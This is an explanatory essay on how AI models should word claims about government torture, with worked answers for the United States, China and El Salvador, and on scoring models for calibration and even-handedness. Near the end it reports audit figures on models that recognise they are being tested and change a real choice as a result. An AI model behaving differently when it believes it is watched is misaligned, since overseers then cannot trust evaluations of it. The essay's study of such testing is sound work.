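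In a study published in 2014, Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's terms on members of the public in 24 countries. People in every country took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so "very likely" sounded less certain than it should have. Putting the numerical range next to the word reduced the problem. Wintle and colleagues found that this also helped with the terms in ICD 203, in a 2019 experiment with 924 people. Readers' interpretations matched the directive 32% of the time with words alone and 66% with the range in brackets. Letting people open a table of definitions or hover over the word hardly helped.

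These results are a reason to question OpenAI's 2025 default of avoiding percentages, at least for questions where a misreading matters. But a percentage can look like a measurement when it is only a judgement. Wording such as "Probably, perhaps three chances in four" avoids some of that false precision. For established claims, the simplest solution is to use no probability word.

### Does the government torture detainees?

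The United States, China and El Salvador need different answers to this question, and the differences have to come from the evidence.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA held suspects in secret prisons abroad. In December 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee published the summary of a study that drew on more than six million pages of CIA records. The study found that the CIA had held at least 119 people and had used "enhanced interrogation techniques" on at least 39 of them. The CIA had earlier told Congress and the public that it had held fewer than 100. Interrogators slammed prisoners against walls, kept some awake for up to 180 hours and waterboarded others, pouring water over their covered faces to cause the sensation of drowning. One prisoner, Gul Rahman, died in November 2002, probably of hypothermia, after CIA personnel left him shackled and half naked on a concrete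 floor.

The CIA and most Republicans on the committee disputed the study's conclusion that these methods had produced no unique intelligence. Critics also objected that the study's staff had not interviewed CIA officers. The CIA's own records describe the methods, so neither objection casts doubt on whether the agency used them.

The label "torture" has strong support, although government lawyers advised in 2002 that the methods were not torture. President Obama said in August 2014 that "we tortured some folks". In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights found that a CIA team's treatment of Khaled El-Masri at Skopje airport was torture. Macedonia had handed him to the CIA because of mistaken identity, and the court held Macedonia responsible. The court has no jurisdiction over the United States.

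The CIA programme ended by January 2009, when Obama restricted interrogators to the methods in the Army's manual. Congress wrote that limit into law in 2015. The Senate study, though excellent evidence about the programme, is therefore weak evidence about conduct now.

Recent evidence is more mixed. In December 2024 body cameras recorded New York prison guards beating Robert Brooks, who was handcuffed and died the next day. A jury convicted one guard of murder, and several others pleaded guilty to manslaughter. The Human Rights Measurement Initiative's practitioners marked the United States down on torture for 2025, partly because of practices in immigration detention. In March and April 2025 the US government sent 252 Venezuelans to CECOT, a maximum-security prison in El Salvador. Human Rights Watch and Cristosal, a Salvadoran human rights organisation, interviewed 40 of them after their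 release and concluded that guards had systematically tortured and abused them.

Some individual cases of torture in China are beyond dispute. Zhao Zuohai confessed under torture to a murder and spent more than ten years in prison, until the supposed victim came home alive in 2010. In 2015 the UN Committee against Torture described torture as "deeply entrenched" in China's criminal justice system. Human Rights Watch searched about 158,000 court verdicts from early 2014 and found 432 in which defendants alleged torture. Judges excluded evidence in only 23 of these cases. Neither figure measures how common torture was, since many defendants wouldn't dare to allege it and some who did may have been lying.

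The evidence on El Salvador comes mainly from released prisoners, families and local organisations. Cristosal documented 153 deaths in custody in the first year of the emergency powers, some with signs of violence. The Venezuelans' testimony is especially useful because they were independent of the other witnesses and spoke outside the Salvadoran government's reach. The two investigations are not fully independent, though, because Cristosal took part in both.

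A good answer for each country could read as follows.

The United States:

> Yes, it has. The CIA tortured detainees in secret prisons after 2001, and a Senate study of CIA records found that the agency used its harshest methods on at least 39 people. That programme ended by 2009. Since then, guards in individual US prisons have beaten prisoners, and courts have convicted some of them. Human rights practitioners say treatment in immigration detention probably got worse in 2025. That year the government also sent 252 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador. Investigators later concluded that guards there tortured them. No records like the CIA's have emerged to show that torture is national policy today. Courts and journalists can investigate many US prisons, but have less access to immigration detention.

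China:

> Yes. Torture by Chinese police is well documented, and the authorities have admitted it in individual cases. In 2015 a UN committee called it "deeply entrenched" in the justice system. In 2022 the UN human rights office found allegations of a pattern of torture in Xinjiang's detention centres credible. The government denies those allegations. Nobody outside the government knows how many people are affected or whether torture is becoming rarer, because independent monitors can't freely visit prisons or speak to prisoners.

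El Salvador:

> Yes, this is well documented. The government began mass arrests under emergency powers in March 2022, and Salvadoran and international organisations have since described beatings and other torture in its prisons. Cristosal recorded 153 deaths in custody in the first year, from all causes. The number of torture victims is unknown. The US State Department mentioned no credible reports of significant abuses in its report on 2024, although detailed reports existed. Cristosal moved its staff out of the country in July 2025, so fewer new reports would not show that conditions had improved.

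All three answers begin with "yes", and none uses "may have" for the torture itself. They differ on the other claims:

| Claim | United States | China | El Salvador |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials tortured detainees | Established for the CIA programme | Established in some cases, well documented as a pattern | Well documented |
| National authorities approved it | Established for the CIA programme | Not established | Not established |
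| Number of victims | At least 39 in the CIA programme | Unknown | Unknown |
| Recent trend | Probably worse in 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Independent access | Fairly good, weaker in immigration detention | Very poor | Poor, and worse since 2025 |

Only the answer about the United States gives a number and describes national approval as established, because Senate staff could read the CIA's files. Neither the number nor the finding shows that the United States tortured more people than China did. The answer opens in the past tense because its strongest evidence concerns a programme that has ended, not because of friendship with the United States. If documents showed senior officials in Washington approving torture in 2026, the answer should change to the present tense. Similar documents from Beijing or San Salvador would change the finding on national approval in the answer about that country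 from "not established" to "established".

### Objections to the rules

Human rights advocates could object that hedging shields perpetrators, because a government that destroys files and frightens witnesses weakens the evidence and so gets softer wording. The rules reduce this advantage by requiring answers to state plainly whatever is known and to mention that the government kept investigators out. "Unknown because the government bars monitors" gives it much less cover than "unproven". But if two governments torture equally often, an honest model will still use weaker words about the one that hides it better. Avoiding this would require stating guesses as facts, which would sometimes accuse governments of things they hadn't done.

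The opposite worry is that plain statements will spread propaganda. Governments and their opponents both invent atrocities, and some now write text for AI models to pick up. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims from a pro-Russian network of about 150 websites. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. A later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found a rate of only about 5%, and linked the errors to topics with few reliable pages. The rates depend heavily on which questions the testers ask. The right defence is to trace claims to independent sources, so that 150 sites with one author count as one source. This works badly in the first days after an attack, when there may be only one witness and nobody has had time to check. During that period a model should stay near the bottom of the wording scale,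 even if the claim later proves true.

Western monitors also set many of the standards for judging governments. Amnesty International is based in London and Human Rights Watch in New York, and the most widely used scores rely on their reports and the State Department's. For this reason, China's government publishes its own annual reports on human rights in the United States. However, the ban on torture is not a Western demand on other countries, since China joined the UN Convention against Torture in 1988, the United States in 1994 and El Salvador in 1996. Much of the evidence also comes from local people, and the firmest findings about China and the United States rest partly on admissions by their own officials. A model should apply the same tests to a claim in a Chinese government report, and accept it if the evidence supports it.

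The objection is stronger when it concerns what monitors choose to study. Physical integrity scores count a prisoner whom guards beat to death but usually not one who dies because the prison can't afford medicine. Such definitions affect which governments look worst, and careful wording can't correct for abuses that no monitor set out to record. But an answer can at least name what it covers, such as "torture and killings by state agents" instead of "human rights".

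Finally, users want short answers, and nine rules could easily produce long ones. Most of the rules change words instead of adding them, though. Each of the three answers fits into a sentence:

- **United States:** "Yes, the CIA tortured detainees after 2001; recent proven cases involve individual guards, and treatment in immigration detention probably worsened in 2025."
- **China:** "Yes, torture by police is well documented, but outsiders can't see enough to tell how common it is."
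- **El Salvador:** "Yes, torture in its prisons since 2022 is well documented, but the number of victims is unknown."

These versions drop the names of sources and most of the dates, which a user can ask for. They keep the act, the rough period where it matters, and the main gap in the evidence. Questions about numbers are harder to shorten. The only accurate one-word answer to "How many people has El Salvador's government tortured?" is "unknown", which some users would take to mean that the torture itself is in doubt.

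## Testing calibration and even-handedness

A developer can find out whether a model follows such rules only by scoring its answers. This takes one score for whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right, and another for whether it treats equally strong evidence the same way for every government.

### Scoring stated confidence

The usual measure of stated confidence is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For each claim, p is the probability the model gave, and the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Then:

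Brier score = mean of (p − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to each of ten claims about abuses, and nine are true. Each true claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the false one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (0.09 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09. A model that hedges by always saying 50% gets a much worse score of 0.25, regardless of which claims are true.

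A model also can't expect to gain by stating more or less confidence than the evidence supports. If a claim has a probability q of being true, the expected score for stating p is:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term depends only on how uncertain the claim is, and the second is the penalty for misstating its probability. For a claim that is 80% likely, stating 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, stating 100% gives 0.20 and stating 50% gives 0.25. Stating even odds is therefore penalized more here than claiming certainty. Two models' scores are comparable only if both answered the same questions, because the first term varies with the questions.

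A model can pass a calibration test without being informative. If half of 100 claims are true, a model that assigns 50% to every claim is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which ones are true. A model that assigns 90% to 50 claims, 45 of them true, and 10% to the other 50, 5 of them true, is also perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is better, 0.09 instead of 0.25, because it separates likely claims from unlikely ones.

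Most AI answers express likelihood in words instead of percentages. Testers can prompt the model for a percentage, or they can ask people to read the answer and write down the probability they took from it. The second method is closer to what users experience. A model might output 95% when a tester requests the probability of torture, while its answers to users say that the government "faces allegations". Those answers would mislead people even though the model's percentages would look well calibrated.

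### How often models guess

In early 2025, Phan and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each answer to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions. Most of the models got fewer than a tenth of the questions right, and the typical gap between their confidence and their accuracy was more than 70 percentage points. The exam makes the problem look worse than it is, because its makers kept only questions that leading models had failed. Developers have also since replaced those models.

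Newer figures measure guessing. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions on subjects such as law, health and the humanities, and allows them to decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, rather than declining to answer, among those it doesn't get right. In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). OpenAI's next models did worse, with 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

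A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures, as is the accuracy of Opus 5.5:

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Right, out of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 79% |

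Opus 5.5 answers more questions correctly than either Gemini model, but its definite answers are less reliable than theirs. More accurate models don't necessarily guess less, since GPT-6.2 Astra has a high rate of guessing and only Claude Fable 5.2 is more accurate.

The best models now do better than those of a year ago, though. The benchmark also gives a net score from −100 to 100, which is positive if a model gives more right answers than wrong ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that when the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on a harder version.

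These figures are only indirect evidence about calibration. They don't show how confident the wrong answers sounded, and some wrong answers may come from false information in the training text rather than guessing. The questions also aren't designed to test what models say about government abuses.

Artificial Analysis does use the Brier score for "decision models", which choose from fixed options and give each a probability. Its score for each question runs from 0 to 100:

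50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

Here p is the probability of the chosen option, and c is 1 if that option is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% earns 99.5 points. A wrong answer earns 9.5 points at 90% and 37.5 at 50%. Testers could score yes-or-no claims about abuses the same way.

### The gap between groups of countries

A model can have a good Brier score overall and still favour some governments, for instance by being slightly too sure about rivals of the United States and slightly too doubtful about its allies. To measure this, testers first sort claims by the strength of the evidence. At each level of strength, they compare the model's average confidence about two groups of countries, A and B:

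even-handedness gap = mean confidence for A − mean confidence for B

The overall gap is the average across the levels. If the model assigns a probability of 85% to claims about rivals and 65% to equally well-supported claims about allies, the gap is 20 points.

Failing to sort claims by strength of evidence can make a fair model look biased. Suppose a model gives 90% to every claim with strong evidence and 50% to every claim with weak evidence, whichever country it concerns. Group A has 80 strong claims and 20 weak ones, and group B has 20 strong and 80 weak. The model's average confidence is 82% for A and 58% for B, a difference of 24 points, but the gap at equal evidence is zero.

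A model can have a gap of zero and still perform poorly. For example, it could assign a 50% probability to every claim, so the test also needs the Brier score. If a model is 20 points too harsh on one ally and 20 points too lenient on another, those errors cancel out in the average for allies, so testers should also publish the differences for individual countries.

### Why swapping country names is a poor test

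The simplest test of fairness is to ask the same question twice, changing only the country's name, but a difference between the answers is not necessarily bias. An accurate model should answer "Does the government of Denmark torture prisoners?" differently from "Does the government of El Salvador torture prisoners?" If every difference counted as bias, a model that wrote "there are allegations" about both countries would get the best score.

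Swapping names inside a set of evidence can also make the evidence implausible. If a tester changed El Salvador to Denmark in the report of 153 deaths in custody, a model that has any information about Denmark would have good reason to doubt the document, and the test would count that doubt as favouritism.

Pairs of real claims with similar evidence avoid both problems. The case of Robert Brooks in New York, with its body-camera footage and convictions, has a close match in Russia. In 2017, a guard's body camera recorded staff at a prison in Yaroslavl beating Yevgeny Makarov. The newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* published the video in 2018, and a Russian court convicted 11 former guards in 2020. The claim under test is that guards beat a prisoner, so it doesn't matter that Brooks died and Makarov survived. A model should state the claim plainly in both cases, because the evidence doesn't justify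 writing "guards beat Brooks" but "guards allegedly beat Makarov".

To decide which claims match, two people could separately rate the evidence for each claim with the country's name removed. They would consider, for example, how many independent sources there are, whether investigators had access, and whether official records support the claim. Testers would keep only pairs in which both raters gave the two claims similar ratings. Claims with little direct evidence are harder to match because a government's past conduct can properly affect the answer, so the raters also need a summary of each country's record on that abuse.

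Using more pairs also makes the estimate of the average gap more precise. If the difference in confidence within a pair has a standard deviation of 20 points, 25 pairs give a 95% interval of about 8 points either side of the average gap, and 100 pairs give about 4. Repeating the same 25 pairs many times averages out noise in the answers, but it can't show whether other cases would give the same result.

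### What Anthropic and OpenAI test

Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political bias in late 2025. Anthropic gives a model two requests on the same disputed topic from opposite political sides, such as one to argue for Democratic healthcare policy and one to argue for Republican healthcare policy. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful and detailed, whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused.

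| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The top four models are too close to rank. Comparing Claude with GPT-5 also isn't quite fair, because Claude's system prompt (its standing instructions) told it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 had no system prompt. But Gemini, which also had no system prompt, got the highest score.

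Using one of the tested models as the grader is a weakness. Anthropic compared Claude's verdicts on even-handedness with GPT-5's and found that they agreed 92% of the time, whereas human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. Agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts are right, since two models can share a bias. Claude and GPT-5 differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. In a test about torture, a grader that did this would pass the evasive answers that testers need to catch.

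OpenAI's test varies the slant of the question. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
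- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing without good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than earlier models. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. The rate among political answers could be much higher, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 2,000 were political, 0.01% of all answers would equal a fifth of the political ones.

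Both tests focus on American politics. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not assess international politics, and OpenAI took its topics mainly from the platforms of the main US parties. OpenAI says early results suggest that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, but it gives no figures. OpenAI's test also left out web search, which many answers about recent abuses depend on.

Pressure from Washington may explain some of this focus. A July 2025 executive order aimed to keep "woke" AI out of government use, though Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) notes that it was unclear how companies could comply. That pressure can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had been reporting on political bias since February 2025, before the order. Its 2026 safety reports still include a test of political even-handedness, alongside tests of social stereotypes and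 election integrity.

Anthropic's main measure rewards equal treatment of opposing views, so it doesn't suit factual questions about abuses. OpenAI's design is easier to adapt. Whether a user asks "Why does this regime torture dissidents?" or "Why do Western media invent torture stories about this country?", the model should give the same facts with the same confidence.

### Where the right answers come from

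Calculating a Brier score requires knowing which claims are true, and for government abuses that often takes decades to establish. The Soviet secret police shot nearly 22,000 Polish prisoners in the Katyn massacre of 1940, and the Soviet government blamed Germany until 1990. British colonial officials tortured detainees in Kenya in the 1950s. The British government acknowledged the torture only in 2013, after survivors had sued and the government had admitted holding hidden colonial files.

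Some claims are also much more likely to be resolved than others. Truth commissions usually begin after a regime has fallen, and survivors need a court that will hear them. Claims about governments that stay in power and keep their archives closed may never be settled. A test built from resolved claims will therefore include many about fallen dictatorships and open democracies, but few about the closed states where calibration is hardest.

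Such selection can make a well-calibrated model look underconfident. Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability to each of 100 claims, and 80 are true. Courts and commissions eventually confirm half of the true claims, but investigators disprove only a tenth of the false ones, because few people keep investigating a claim when they find nothing to support it. The resolved set then has 40 true claims and 2 false ones, so about 95% are true. A developer who trained the model to assign such claims a 95% probability would make it overconfident, because only 80% of the original 100 are true.

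Taking the answers from monitors' reports would be quicker, but the test would then inherit whatever the monitors missed. Imagine ten closed prisons. Guards torture people in six of them, and monitors have found out about one. One model says torture is 60% likely in each prison, and another says 10%:

| | Brier score against the truth | Brier score against monitors' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model that says 60% | 0.24 | 0.34 |
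| Model that says 10% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The worse model looks far better when scored against the monitors' reports. A developer who trained a model on those scores would teach it that no torture happens in prisons without reports. Using the State Department's report on Guatemala for 1982 as an answer key would have had the same effect.

### A workable test set

No single source of answers is good enough, but a test can combine several kinds of claim:

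| Kind of claim | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Since confirmed | British officials tortured detainees in Kenya | Calibration |
| Since shown false | Iraqi soldiers took babies out of incubators in Kuwait | Calibration, and resistance to propaganda |
| Matched on evidence | Guards beat Brooks in New York; guards beat Makarov in Yaroslavl | Even-handedness |
| Still open | More than 10,000 people died in Iran's January 2026 crackdown | Calibration, once the answer is known |

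Test designers need to search deliberately for false claims because so few are formally investigated. The claims should concern many kinds of government, or a model could do well by believing every accusation against dictatorships and doubting the rest. In April 2002, for example, a Palestinian official alleged that Israeli forces had killed about 500 people in the Jenin refugee camp. A UN report later that year gave 52 confirmed Palestinian deaths and found the higher figure unsubstantiated. A test should include "Israeli forces killed about 500 people in Jenin" as a false claim and "Israeli forces killed Palestinians in Jenin" as a true one, to show whether a model can reject the inflated number without denying that the killings happened.

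Models have probably read about all these cases, so a correct answer may show only that the model remembers the outcome. Testers can reduce this problem by changing names and places and supplying only the evidence available before the case was resolved. They can then ask the model to identify the case. If it can, the item tests memory. Testers can also use rulings issued after the model was trained. For example, a model trained before November 19, 2026 can't have memorised the International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar, so testers could ask it how likely the Court was to find genocide. One ruling can't show whether a model is calibrated, however.

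For the matched pairs, the model has to see the country's name, because the test measures how the name affects its answers, but the graders should not see it. Testers can replace the names of countries, cities, leaders and ethnic groups with neutral labels, then ask graders afterwards to guess the country. If they guess right much more often than chance, the remaining details still identify it. Graders should also record specific features of each answer, such as whether it states that the beating happened and how sure it sounds, because an evasive answer can still get a good general mark for fairness.

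Each question should appear in several languages, with native speakers checking that the translated terms are equally strong. Artificial Analysis has a "symmetry" score for reworded questions that would also work for translations. A question scores 0 if the model's most likely answer changes between versions. Otherwise, the probability of that answer is rescaled so that chance is 0 and certainty is 1, and the score is 1 minus the range across versions. For a yes-or-no question, 90% becomes 0.8 and 70% becomes 0.4, so a model that gives torture a 90% probability in English and 70% in Arabic would score 0.6. If the Arabic probability were 40%, the score would be 0.

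Developers could train on a public test, on purpose or by accident, so some of the claims should stay private. When Artificial Analysis compared public and private questions on its factual benchmark across 86 models, the average scores differed by 0.2 points. That suggests leaks had hardly affected that benchmark, and the same comparison would show whether they had affected this test.

Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. In Anthropic's audits, 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2 transcripts showed signs that the model thought it was being tested and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. As cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic's report gives little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. The audits didn't test factual questions, so the percentage may not apply to them.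 But a model that noticed similar questions about New York and Yaroslavl could easily guess their purpose. Testers should put the two questions in separate conversations, word them as ordinary users would, and compare the results with a sample of real conversations.

The open claims take the longest to test. Testers would record each model's probability with the date, then wait for archival records, a court ruling or a census of graves to settle the question. By then developers will have retired the model, so they can't use the result to correct it. The result can still show whether the method that produced the model's probabilities worked, including for countries whose records were closed when the model answered.
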